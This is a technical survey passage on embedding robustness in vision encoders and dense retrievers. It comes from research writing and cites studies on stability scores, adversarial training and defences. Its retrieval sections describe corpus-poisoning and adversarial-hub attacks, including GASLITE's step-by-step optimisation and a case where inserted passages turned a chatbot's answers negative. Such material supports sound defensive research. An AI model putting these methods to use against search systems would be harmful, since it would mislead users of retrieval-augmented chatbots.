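Developers would probably benefit most from using stability scores to rank encoders, but this use has the least support. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* finds that vision transformers had a smaller radius than ResNets of similar size for all nine edits. In the CLIP family, the larger models were mostly less stable than the smaller ones, while the larger of the two DINOv2 models was more stable. These results don't show which encoder keeps its accuracy best, because the study ran tasks on only two of the six encoders, each with a different kind of classifier.

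The ranking of encoders also depends on the edit. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2 ViT-L and 0.084 for the CLIP model of the same size. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, 0.146 compared with 0.108. To give each encoder a single score, a developer would have to estimate how common each edit is in practice.

The same study shows that a ranking by stability alone can be badly wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the CLIP encoder on 20,000 ImageNet pictures and their JPEG versions. As in DeACL, one part of the loss rewarded stability. The other part, here weighted by λ, kept the embeddings of unchanged pictures close to the original encoder's.

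| Encoder | Average radius | Accuracy on unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.084 | 68.38% |
| λ = 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |
| λ = 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |

The most stable encoder's accuracy was barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, because nothing in its loss preserved the differences between pictures. At λ = 1, the radius fell by more than a quarter and accuracy barely dropped. But the study reports the fine-tuned encoders' accuracy only on unedited pictures, so it does not show that the smaller radius helped with compressed ones.

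Comparing the vision-language models in Wani and colleagues' study also calls for caution. The table shows how printed text affected three of them. Movement is again the cosine distance by which the freely written answer shifted, as a percentage of the distance between unrelated pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Movement | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 78% | 19.2% |
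| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 18% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 21% | 31.6% |

Qwen's embeddings moved about four times as far as those of either Gemma model, yet Qwen changed the fewest answers. Dividing by the distance between unrelated pictures puts the models on a common scale, but it doesn't account for how close their answers already were to changing. Within the Gemma family, the larger model's embeddings moved more, and it changed more answers. Wani and colleagues advise against comparing the absolute sizes of these movements between families, since the models resize pictures differently and the same change to a picture may be stronger for one than for another.

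More accurate models weren't more consistent. Accuracy rose from 61.7% in Qwen3-VL-2B to 65.4% in the 4B version, but the share of answers changed by printed text also rose, from 19.2% to 27.0%. In the 8B version, that share was 19.6%, about the same as in the 2B version.

### A stability score without perturbed inputs

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), the largest comparison of encoders, tested 170 image models from 36 families on six datasets. It used a different kind of score, called Shesha, which doesn't involve perturbing images. The embedding dimensions are randomly split into two halves, and the distances between all pairs of images are computed from each half. Shesha is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits.

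Suppose an embedding has four numbers. The first two separate animals from vehicles, and the last two separate indoor from outdoor scenes. If we split the embedding between the second and third numbers, the correlation between distances in the two halves is near zero. A linear probe that uses all four numbers can still learn either distinction perfectly.

Rotating the whole embedding space also changes the score. In one demonstration, a rotation lowered it from 0.903 to almost zero without changing any distance between full embeddings. A linear probe with its weights rotated in the same way would give identical answers, so the score alone cannot determine how well a probe on the full embedding performs.

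Raju compared the stability score with LogME, which estimates how well a linear probe would do on a labelled dataset. DINOv2 combined good transfer with low stability on most datasets. The table shows DINOv2's rank among the 36 families, where 1 means the best transfer, the highest stability or the least variable probe accuracy. Raju measured this variability by training probes on 100 random halves of the embedding's dimensions.

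| Dataset | Transfer | Stability | Least variable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 36 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 35 | 4 |
| Flowers-102 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| DTD (textures) | 13 | 29 | 5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Oxford Pets | 12 | 33 | 3 |

Among the 35 families other than DINOv2, stability and transfer had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.21, which was not statistically significant, so DINOv2 does not show that good encoders must be unstable. DINOv3 was more stable, averaging 0.722 compared with 0.485 for DINOv2, although its average transfer score was lower (0.976 compared with 1.286). From the large version of DINOv2 to the large version of DINOv3, stability on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.339 to 0.730 while transfer stayed about the same. The two generations differ in many ways, so Raju does not attribute the change to any one part of the training.

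The test most relevant to robustness used the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at their highest strength. If stability predicted robustness, more stable models should have had a smaller drop in transfer score. After adjusting for transfer on clean images, Raju found a rank correlation between stability and the drop of −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, where more stable models tended to lose slightly more. Raju concludes that there is no consistent link and warns against using Shesha as a general robustness score.

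The score did somewhat better at predicting probe variability, which it was designed to do. After the same adjustment, more stable models had less variable probes on five of the six datasets, with rank correlations between −0.32 and −0.51. Transfer predicted variability more consistently, with a clear relationship on all six. DINOv2 is again an exception, since its probes were among the least variable on the datasets where its stability was among the lowest.

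Shesha and DivergenceRadius can rank the same encoders in opposite orders. For six of the nine common edits, DINOv2 ViT-L had a smaller radius, meaning it was more stable, than the CLIP model of the same size. By Raju's Shesha score, CLIP models were more stable than the group of self-supervised models that includes DINOv2. These results don't contradict each other, because DivergenceRadius measures what an edit does to the embedding, while Shesha measures how evenly information is spread over the embedding's numbers. Calling an encoder "stable" therefore means little without naming the score.

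### Which defence works

For their 45 adversarially trained digit networks, Ismalej and colleagues used three single-step attacks, each at five budgets and with three random starts. Every network trained on only 1,000 images. All three attacks follow the gradient g of the loss, but they scale it differently:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the full budget: ε · sign(g).
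- The L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change: ε · g / ‖g‖₂.
- The scaled L∞ attack changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient by the full budget, and the others in proportion: ε · g / ‖g‖∞.

The scaled L∞ attack is much weaker than FGSM at the same budget. For three pixels with gradients of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a budget of 32 levels, FGSM would change each pixel by 32 levels, while the scaled attack would change them by 32, 3.2 and 0.32. At the largest budget, the Euclidean length of the actual changes averaged 2.63 for FGSM, 1.50 for the L2 attack and 0.64 for the scaled attack.

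Ismalej and colleagues first tested each defended network against the attack it had trained on. At the largest budget, the network trained on the scaled L∞ attack lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 39.8 for the L2 network and 32.6 for the FGSM network. The L∞ network therefore looks the most robust, although its geometry looked the worst. Averaged over all three attacks, its normalised displacement was 0.233, the largest of the three defences, and only 30% of its perturbed images still had their original among the ten nearest neighbours.

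This comparison pairs accuracy under one attack with geometric measures averaged over three. The accuracy tests were also unequal. At a budget of 8/255, an undefended network lost 23.2 points under FGSM but only 5.5 under the scaled L∞ attack. The paper's full results allow a fairer comparison because they cover every defence under every attack. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at the largest budget.

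| Training | FGSM | L2 attack | Scaled L∞ attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 80.1 | 38.0 | 67.9 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 | 29.9 |
| L2 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| Scaled L∞ | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 | 52.0 |

Averaged over the three attacks, the accuracy losses rank the defences in the same order as the geometric measures, with FGSM training best and scaled L∞ training worst. The order is the same at the next two lower budgets. The network trained on the scaled L∞ attack appeared successful because it was tested against that attack, the weakest of the three. The other two defended networks lost less accuracy under the same attack.

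When each network is tested only under its own attack, geometry and accuracy rank the networks the same way. The network trained on the scaled L∞ attack had a displacement of 0.133, smaller than the FGSM network's 0.206, and it also lost less accuracy. The rankings reverse only when accuracy and geometry are measured on different sets of attacks. Ismalej and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack and note that testing all networks on common attacks brings the rankings together.

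Stability scores agree most closely with the average loss of accuracy. The L2 defence had the highest average accuracy at the largest perturbation budget, 58.1% compared with 55.9% for FGSM training, because FGSM training had lowered accuracy on unchanged images.

The drop in accuracy was not proportional to displacement either. Under the FGSM attack at the largest budget, training on the scaled L∞ attack reduced displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, but reduced the drop in accuracy by only 16%. Training on FGSM halved displacement and reduced the drop in accuracy by 62%.

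The three-dimensional map used for the main geometric results also exaggerates some of the instability. When FGSM attacked the undefended network with a budget of 16/255, only 25% of the perturbed images had their original among their ten nearest neighbours on the map, compared with about 87% in the full embeddings. For the network trained and attacked with the scaled L∞ attack, the figures at this budget were 84% on the map and 100% in the full embeddings.

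For the full embeddings, the squared maximum mean discrepancy and the loss of accuracy disagree in one case that the choice of attack can't explain. Under the L2 attack at the largest budget, the discrepancy was 0.0065 for the network trained on the scaled L∞ attack and 0.0089 for the FGSM network, so the first network's embeddings had shifted less as a whole. Yet it lost 66.6 points of accuracy, while the FGSM network lost only 47.0. Averaged over the three attacks, the discrepancy again ranks the defences in the same order as the losses of accuracy.

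All these attacks take a single step, so stronger attacks might change both rankings. The attacks also use the correct labels and the network's own head, and the geometric scores measure how far the perturbed images move in the embedding space. Anyone who can compute these scores can also measure accuracy directly on the same images, so using the scores to predict whether a defence will fail saves no work. The scores may still help to explain why it fails.

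## Search systems, where distance decides the result

An embedding-based search system returns the k stored items whose embeddings are most similar to the query's, usually by cosine similarity or the dot product. A dense retriever is a system of this kind that searches text. Many chatbots use one to find passages and add them to the language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

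A trained head can ignore some directions of the embedding space, but a search system compares whole embeddings, so almost any movement changes the similarity scores and may change the ranking. For a query q and two stored items a and b, the dot product ranks a above b when

(a − b) · q > 0

Ranking stored items by their dot product with a query q follows the same rule as a linear probe, with stored items in place of class weights. If item a ranks above item b, the query's margin before they swap places is (a − b) · q / ‖a − b‖. Suppose all three vectors have length one, q has a cosine of 0.80 with a and 0.79 with b, and a and b have a cosine of 0.70 with each other. A shift of about 0.013 in q is then enough to swap them. A collection may hold millions of passages, so a query can have many competitors this close together.

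In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds an item to the collection, which also adds a row of weights to this "probe". The attack is realistic because many collections draw on public sources such as Wikipedia and web forums. It doesn't require changing anyone's query, unlike the attacks on image retrieval with DINOv2, or paraphrasing it, unlike the attacks in the theory of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari.

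### Isotropy

Isotropy is how evenly embeddings spread over the directions of their space. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) measures it in two ways. The average pairwise cosine is the mean cosine similarity of many random pairs of embeddings. It is close to 0 if the embeddings point in all directions and close to 1 if they form a narrow cone. IsoScore measures how evenly the embeddings' variance is spread across the dimensions. It is close to 1 if all dimensions vary equally and close to 0 if a few account for almost all the variance.

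The two measures can disagree, as three sets of four embeddings show.

| Embeddings | Average pairwise cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −0.33 | 1 |
| (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 0), (3, −1) | 0.93 | 1 |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 0) | −0.33 | 0 |

Adding (3, 0) to every embedding in the top row gives the middle row. This moves all four into a narrow cone without changing their variance around the mean, so only the average cosine changes. The embeddings in the bottom row lie on a single line, which IsoScore detects but the average cosine does not.

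### Hubs

Hubs are items that appear in unusually many neighbour lists. Researchers usually identify them by Nₖ(x), the number of queries that have item x among their k nearest items.

Suppose three queries are at right angles to one another. Each has one correct item, which has a cosine of 0.5 with its own query and 0 with the other two, so N₁ is 1 for every item. If we add an item midway between the three queries, its cosine with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it becomes the top result for all three. Its N₁ is 3, and every correct item's N₁ falls to 0. If the correct items had cosines of 0.6 with their own queries, the new item would come second on every list, so its N₁ would be 0 and its N₂ would be 3.

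Hubs also arise without an attacker. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. One reason, given in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), is that items near the centre of the data tend to be closer to everything else.

Hubs leave fewer places on the result lists for other items. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 web passages and recorded the ten nearest passages for each. With one encoder, 97.45% of the passages appeared on no list. At least 30% had to be missing because 6,980 lists of ten have only 69,800 places, and the encoder's hubs account for the rest.

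### Placing one item near many queries

To create a hub deliberately, an attacker needs an item with a high average similarity to many queries. For queries q₁, …, qₙ and an item p,

average of qᵢ · p = q̄ · p

where q̄ is the mean of the query embeddings. The attacker therefore has to aim at only one point, however many queries there are. If all vectors have length one, the best item points in the direction of q̄, and its average cosine with the queries is the length of q̄. For a large set of queries with an average pairwise cosine of c, this length is about √c.

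This suggests why anisotropy might help the attacker. If c is 0.04, an item in the central direction has an average cosine of only 0.2 with the queries, but if c is 0.64, it has 0.8. Correct items also have higher cosines in a narrow cone, so the comparison has to include them. Suppose every query and every item contains the same common component, and unrelated texts have a cosine of c for that reason alone. Let r be the cosine between a query and its correct item after removing the common component. The correct item then has a cosine of c + (1 − c)r with the query, and the attacker's item has √c. The attacker wins if

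r < √c / (1 + √c)

The limit rises from 0.17 at c = 0.04 to 0.44 at c = 0.64, so in this simplified model a central item outranks more of the correct items when the cone is narrower. Real encoders also differ in r, which could cancel the effect.

The attacker still has to find an input with the desired embedding. PGD can do this for images and sound by making small changes to a file the attacker chooses. Text is harder because words cannot change by small amounts. Attackers therefore use a method called HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which word replacements would raise the similarity most, then tests the most promising ones.

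One item may not be enough for very different queries. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) points out that texts on different topics form separate clusters, so the overall centre may lie outside all of them. Attackers therefore usually group the queries and make one item for each group.

### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, developed a stronger attack of this kind, GASLITE. The inserted passage is a fixed statement the attacker wants people to see, followed by 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that the attack can change freely.

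1. Average the embeddings of the sample queries to get the target.
2. Fill the 100 free places with arbitrary text.
3. Make 50 copies of this text, each with one random token replaced, and average the gradients of their similarity to the target.
4. Choose 20 of the 100 places at random. At each in turn, use the gradient to pick 128 promising replacements, calculate their actual similarity and keep the best.
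5. Repeat from step 3 until 100 rounds are complete.

The attack also discards replacements that would turn into different tokens once the passage is saved as ordinary text. An earlier HotFlip attack lacked this check, which was one reason for its weaker results.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine popular retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. They measured success on queries the attack had not used, except when the attacker knew the exact query.

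| What the attacker knows | Passages inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | Top result for all 50 queries on all nine retrievers |
| Sample queries about one concept | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of the queries on six of nine retrievers |
| Sample queries on all subjects | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of the queries on most retrievers |

The attack on a single query always worked, so geometry made a difference only when a passage had to rank well for many queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well a passage would perform if its embedding matched the target exactly. For single concepts, GASLITE achieved most of that performance, so the remaining differences between retrievers probably come more from their embedding spaces than from weaknesses in the attack's search.

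They link vulnerability to two properties, the first of which is scoring by dot product. Doubling the length of a passage's embedding doubles its dot product with every query, so an attack can raise the passage's score by lengthening the embedding as well as by changing its direction. On Contriever, a dot-product retriever that many earlier studies used, a single passage reached the top ten for every query about a concept. A filter for unusually long embeddings stopped the standard attack on a version of Contriever. An adapted attack that limited the embedding's length got past the filter but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries.

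The second property is anisotropy. Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. In the single-query test, the attacker's statement without any optimised text had an average cosine with the queries of 0.685 on E5 and 0.016 on MiniLM, although it was unrelated to them. Ben-Tov and Sharif find that attack success rises with the average cosine between random texts, but they leave the question of cause to future work. The retrievers also differ in design and training.

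The attack also worked on a complete chatbot. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten passages, each containing a negative statement about Harry Potter, to the text of the seven novels, which the chatbot searched with MiniLM. They had optimised these passages on MS MARCO queries, not on the novels. The chatbot retrieved three passages per question, and at least one of the ten was among them for 65% of the 20 test questions, compared with 5% for the statement alone. The attack turned 35% of the chatbot's answers negative.

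### Adversarial hubs in image and sound search

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, turned ordinary pictures and sound clips into hubs. In their main experiment, they used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO dataset. The encoder, ImageBind, embeds text, images and sound in the same space. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then ran PGD on a photograph for 1,000 steps with a budget of 16/255 to bring its embedding close to that average.

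The altered photograph became the top result for 21,136 captions. The most frequent natural hub was the top result for 102, and the average photograph for five. Over 100 repetitions, the altered photograph was the top result for 85.1% of captions on average, or 62.8% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The share of captions whose top result was correct fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. But correct photographs appeared in the top ten almost as often as before (79.8%, down from 81.0%), because one inserted item takes only one place. The harm therefore depends on how many results the user or chatbot reads.

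As in the example with three queries, this attack works so well because an item that is moderately close to everything ranks above correct items that are not very close to anything. Zhang and colleagues report that in ImageBind, a photograph has an average cosine of only 0.311 with its own caption, while the attack produced photographs that averaged 0.392 with the captions. The centre of the captions has an average cosine of 0.454 with them, which is close to the square root of the cosine between two random captions (√0.219 ≈ 0.47).

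Image-to-image search was more robust. In a test with 200 bird photographs, the hub was the top result for only 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Image embeddings are closer to one another than to text embeddings, so it is harder for the hub to outrank the correct results.

### Why a defence against natural hubs missed concept hubs

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for a single concept. They either chose all captions containing a certain word, or divided the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning and chose one cluster. They then tested querybank normalisation, a defence against natural hubs. It keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers an item's score if the item is very similar to many of them. The table shows how often each hub was the top result for the queries it targeted.

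| Type of hub | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions with one word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| One cluster of captions | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The defence stopped the universal hub because that hub is close to typical queries of every kind. A concept hub is close mainly to queries about its concept, which make up only a small part of the query bank, so the defence barely lowers its score. An ordinary photograph of a car is also close to queries about cars, and a defence that penalised images for that closeness would damage normal search.

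The 100% figure probably overstates the danger, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have built each concept hub from the same captions they tested it on. When they used captions from other datasets, cluster hubs were still the top result for 72% to 97% of the targeted queries.

### When one global check is enough

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They check each new document before it enters a text collection, using 5,571 test queries called sentinels. The score is the share of sentinels for which the document would enter the top ten:

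h(d) = (number of sentinels with the document d in their top ten) / 5,571

Documents above a threshold go to quarantine. Pathak and Sharma set the threshold at 0.0007, or about four sentinels, so that it would quarantine 1% of ordinary documents.

They then tested whether scoring each topic separately would catch concept hubs that the global score missed. Their attack pushed a hub towards one topic and, with increasing strength, away from all other queries.

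| Strength of the push away from other topics | Share of its topic's queries reached | Share of all sentinels reached | Hubs the global check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

In this experiment, the separate check for each topic never caught more hubs than the global check. The same was true for four other encoders and a second collection. For hubs made from real text with HotFlip, the global check caught 91% on average and the separate check caught 85%.

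Pathak and Sharma attribute this to anisotropy. If the query centres of all topics point roughly the same way, a document cannot move towards one topic without also moving towards the others. The hubs in the table reached far beyond their own topics, which fits this account. But Pathak and Sharma's comparison of encoders does not support it well. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between each topic's centre and the overall centre, which ranged from 0.47 for MiniLM to 0.96 for e5-large. The separate check added nothing even on MiniLM, the least anisotropic encoder, and the global check did worst on e5-large, the most anisotropic, where it caught only 58% of concept hubs.

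The low threshold may be a simpler explanation. The sentinels included half of the queries on every topic, about 15 per topic on average. A hub that reached 59% of the sentinels in its own topic would enter about nine lists there alone, more than twice the threshold. The main exception that Pathak and Sharma found also fits this explanation. Both checks could miss a hub in a narrow medical domain with only 50 queries, and therefore few sentinels.

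The two studies also tested different defences, since querybank normalisation adjusts the ranking without removing the item, while Pathak and Sharma's check excludes items that appear in too many results. Counting appearances would probably have caught Zhang and colleagues' cluster hubs, which reached the top ten for 18.4% of captions, compared with 0.2% for an average photograph. The word hubs did so for only 0.7% and would have been harder to distinguish from popular photographs.

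*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a detector's results can depend on the number of alerts it is allowed. The researchers hid ten concept hubs and 15 harmless universal hubs among about 5,000 items, and allowed the detector only ten alerts. A global scan found none of the concept hubs because the harmless hubs used up all ten alerts, even though a concept hub scored higher than an ordinary item in 99.5% of comparisons. A scan limited to queries on the right topic found all ten concept hubs.

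Pathak and Sharma avoid this problem by accepting more alerts, and their check also stopped 86% of natural hubs. The score does not distinguish harmless hubs from hostile ones, so someone would have to review these documents or find out where they came from.

### Language-model retrievers and changed queries

Most of the retrievers in these experiments are small, but Li and colleagues tested six newer ones built from large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are for general use, and ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed are for queries that require reasoning. For comparison, they also tested two smaller retrievers of an older design, Contriever and BGE-M3.

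They changed queries in five ways, which need no attacker.

| Variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Misspelling | "party" becomes "paryt" |
| Reordering | "who plays the doc in back to the future" becomes "who back the doc in plays to the future" |
| Synonym | "come out" becomes "arriving out" |
| Paraphrase | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" becomes "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" |
| Keywords only | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" |

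Li and colleagues measured the percentage loss in nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. The retrievers differed most clearly on misspellings. On MS MARCO, Contriever lost about 42% of its score, DIVER and ReasonEmbed about 27%, and BGE-M3 about 17%, while the three general-purpose language models lost only 6% to 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also built from language models, so building a retriever this way is not enough to make it robust to typing errors.

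Synonyms lowered every retriever's performance by 22% to 27% on MS MARCO. Paraphrases lowered it by 13% to 20% there but only about 3% on HotpotQA, another question collection. Queries average 6 words on MS MARCO and 17.6 on HotpotQA, and a longer query gives the retriever more unchanged or redundant information to use. Some of the loss may also be correct behaviour. In the paraphrase example, a character named King becomes the king of Tekken, which slightly changes the ideal results.

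No retriever was the most robust to every change, so a single robustness score would hide differences between them. When two words were swapped, Contriever lost only about 3% on the question collection Natural Questions (NQ), a smaller drop than for several of the language models.

### Corpus poisoning against the same retrievers

Li and colleagues also ran a HotFlip attack with full access to each retriever. They grouped the training queries into 50 clusters, made one 50-token passage for each cluster, and inserted these into collections of millions of passages. The table shows the percentage of new queries for which at least one of the inserted passages reached the top 20.

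| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |

Contriever, the only one of the eight that uses the dot product, was by far the most vulnerable, as Ben-Tov and Sharif had also found. The low figures for the others may understate their vulnerability, because a failed attack gives only a lower limit. On one concept, GASLITE was at least 40% more successful than the older HotFlip attack in every case, and it worked about as well on a small version of Qwen3 as on the average retriever. GTE's result of zero may reflect real robustness, but nobody has shown that a stronger attack would also fail.

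Passages made for one retriever had a success rate below 1% on every other retriever tested. However, an attacker doesn't always need the model's weights. *TROPT* (2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only as an online service. Ten passages among 8 million reached the top results for most queries about Harry Potter. In image search, Zhang and colleagues found that hubs transferred well between encoders with a shared design. Hubs made without access to ImageBind were its top result for 76.9% of captions, because one of the encoders used to make them had nearly the same image component. On AudioCLIP, which has a different design, the figure was 0.2%.

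### Which geometric measures tracked robustness

Li and colleagues then compared three measures (the average pairwise cosine, IsoScore and the mean spectral norm) with the losses from changed queries and the success of poisoning. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so one might expect an encoder with small norms to react less to small changes. They left out Contriever because embedding length distorts its results, so each correlation covers seven retrievers.

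| Measure | Compared with | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Loss from misspellings | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Average cosine | Loss from synonyms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| IsoScore | Success of poisoning | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Spectral norm | Loss from misspellings | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Spectral norm | Loss from keywords only | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Spectral norm | Success of poisoning | 0.01 | 0.39 | −0.04 |

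Retrievers with a high average cosine lost more from misspellings and synonyms on all three collections, although the two HotpotQA correlations narrowly missed statistical significance. On MS MARCO, a high average cosine also correlated with larger losses from reordering (0.92) and more successful poisoning (0.91). The correlation for paraphrases was significant only on HotpotQA (0.79). The average cosine therefore seems to be a better indicator of how a retriever handles surface changes to a query than of how it handles paraphrases.

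IsoScore had no consistent relationship with query changes. Its correlations with poisoning were positive, which would mean that retrievers that use their dimensions more evenly are easier to attack, but none was significant. The correlations with the spectral norm, averaged over layers, were not significant either. That average ignores how the layers combine, and swapping one word for another is not a small step in a continuous space.

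The high correlations for the average cosine are unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues report at least seven significant results among 18 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. But with seven retrievers, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.99. The comparisons also all use the same retrievers, so they are not independent.

A few retrievers may account for most of the pattern. On MS MARCO, BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed all performed much worse with misspellings, and they were the only three of the seven retrievers for which poisoning succeeded on more than 1% of queries. Any other property these three share, such as something in their training data, would correlate with both results just as well.

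Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. From the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (8 billion), the loss from misspellings on NQ fell from 17.4% to 10.1%, and the success rate of poisoning on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% to 11.0%. Size did not help in every test, and it cannot explain why GTE resisted poisoning better than the slightly larger Qwen3.

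### A diagnostic sign or a cause?

Li and colleagues tested whether a high average cosine makes retrievers fragile by fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3 retriever on MS MARCO with an added penalty for high cosines between documents. The retriever did not become consistently more robust to the five query variations, even though the average cosine on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, fell from 0.801 to 0.139. Search quality on FiQA, measured by nDCG@10, stayed at 35.5.

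Adding the same vector b to every stored passage changes all their dot products with a query q by the same amount, q · b. The ranking stays the same for every query, misspelled or not, but the average cosine between passages can change greatly. For example, the passages (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine of 0.995. Qwen3 ranks by cosine similarity, for which the ranking result holds exactly only if the shifted passage vectors all have the same length. Still, the example shows that a training penalty can lower the average cosine by removing a common component that had little effect on the ranking.

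The effect of a misspelling depends on how far it moves the query's embedding relative to the small differences between competing passages. The average cosine measures neither the movement nor those differences. Some feature of training may cause both a high average cosine and fragility. If so, a high average cosine is a good reason to test a retriever with misspelled queries, but changing the cosine alone would not make the retriever less fragile.

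The experiment used one small model and one kind of penalty, so it does not rule out every causal effect. Its results also cover only changed queries. There is a clearer reason to expect an effect on poisoning, because queries that form a narrow cone are closer to a central passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest training for isotropy as a possible defence. Testing that would require running a strong attack such as GASLITE on the same retriever before and after applying the penalty.

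GTE, the most stable retriever overall, processes each word using the words both before and after it, whereas most language models use only the words before it. Li and colleagues also converted the small Qwen3 retriever to work in both directions and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, again without a consistent gain. The conversion may need far more training than they gave it, and GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to show what else could explain its stability.

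## Perturbing a language model's internal vectors directly

Many researchers directly change the vectors that a language model computes from text. These changes are much easier to optimise than changes to the text itself, such as misspelling a query or adding a passage to a collection. A language model first splits its input into tokens, then replaces each token with a vector from its embedding table, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. These token embeddings are the model's first internal vectors, whereas the embeddings discussed so far are mostly an encoder's output. The rest of the network works only with the token embeddings and their order.

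Someone who can only type text is limited to the vectors in the embedding table. No token lies one-twentieth of the way from "good" to "bad", so a gradient may point in a direction in which no token lies. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the search for the worst text as a hard combinatorial problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and an attack can test only a tiny share of them.

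Vectors can change by any amount, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that attacking one training example takes 2,570 passes through the model with an earlier text-based method and 20 with a ten-step vector attack.

### Word perturbations as a training aid

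Adversarial training on token embeddings has the same min-max form as on images:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, E(x) + δ, y) ]

Here E(x) is the list of token embeddings for the text x, and δ is the perturbation added to it. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, approximated the inner maximum with a single step:

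δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings. A model can make a fixed budget harmless by lengthening its embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to a standard size.

On film reviews from IMDB, a variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones. Miyato and colleagues used the method only to make the classifier generalise better. They did not present it as a defence, because a perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

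*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several inner steps instead of one. Each step requires a pass through the model, which also yields a gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients across all the steps and then updates the weights once, whereas standard PGD training uses only the weight gradient from the final perturbation. FreeLB raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

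### Why vector robustness and text robustness differ

Zhu and colleagues call their vector attack "strictly stronger" than a text attack because it can change embeddings in ways that text cannot. The vector attack is strictly stronger only if its budget also covers every change that text can make. Suppose a classifier labels a one-word review positive if the first number in its token embedding is above zero.

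- "Decent" has the embedding (0.04, 1), and the only word an attacker may put in its place is "fine", at (0.5, 0.9). A vector perturbation of length 0.05 can change the label, but the text attack cannot.
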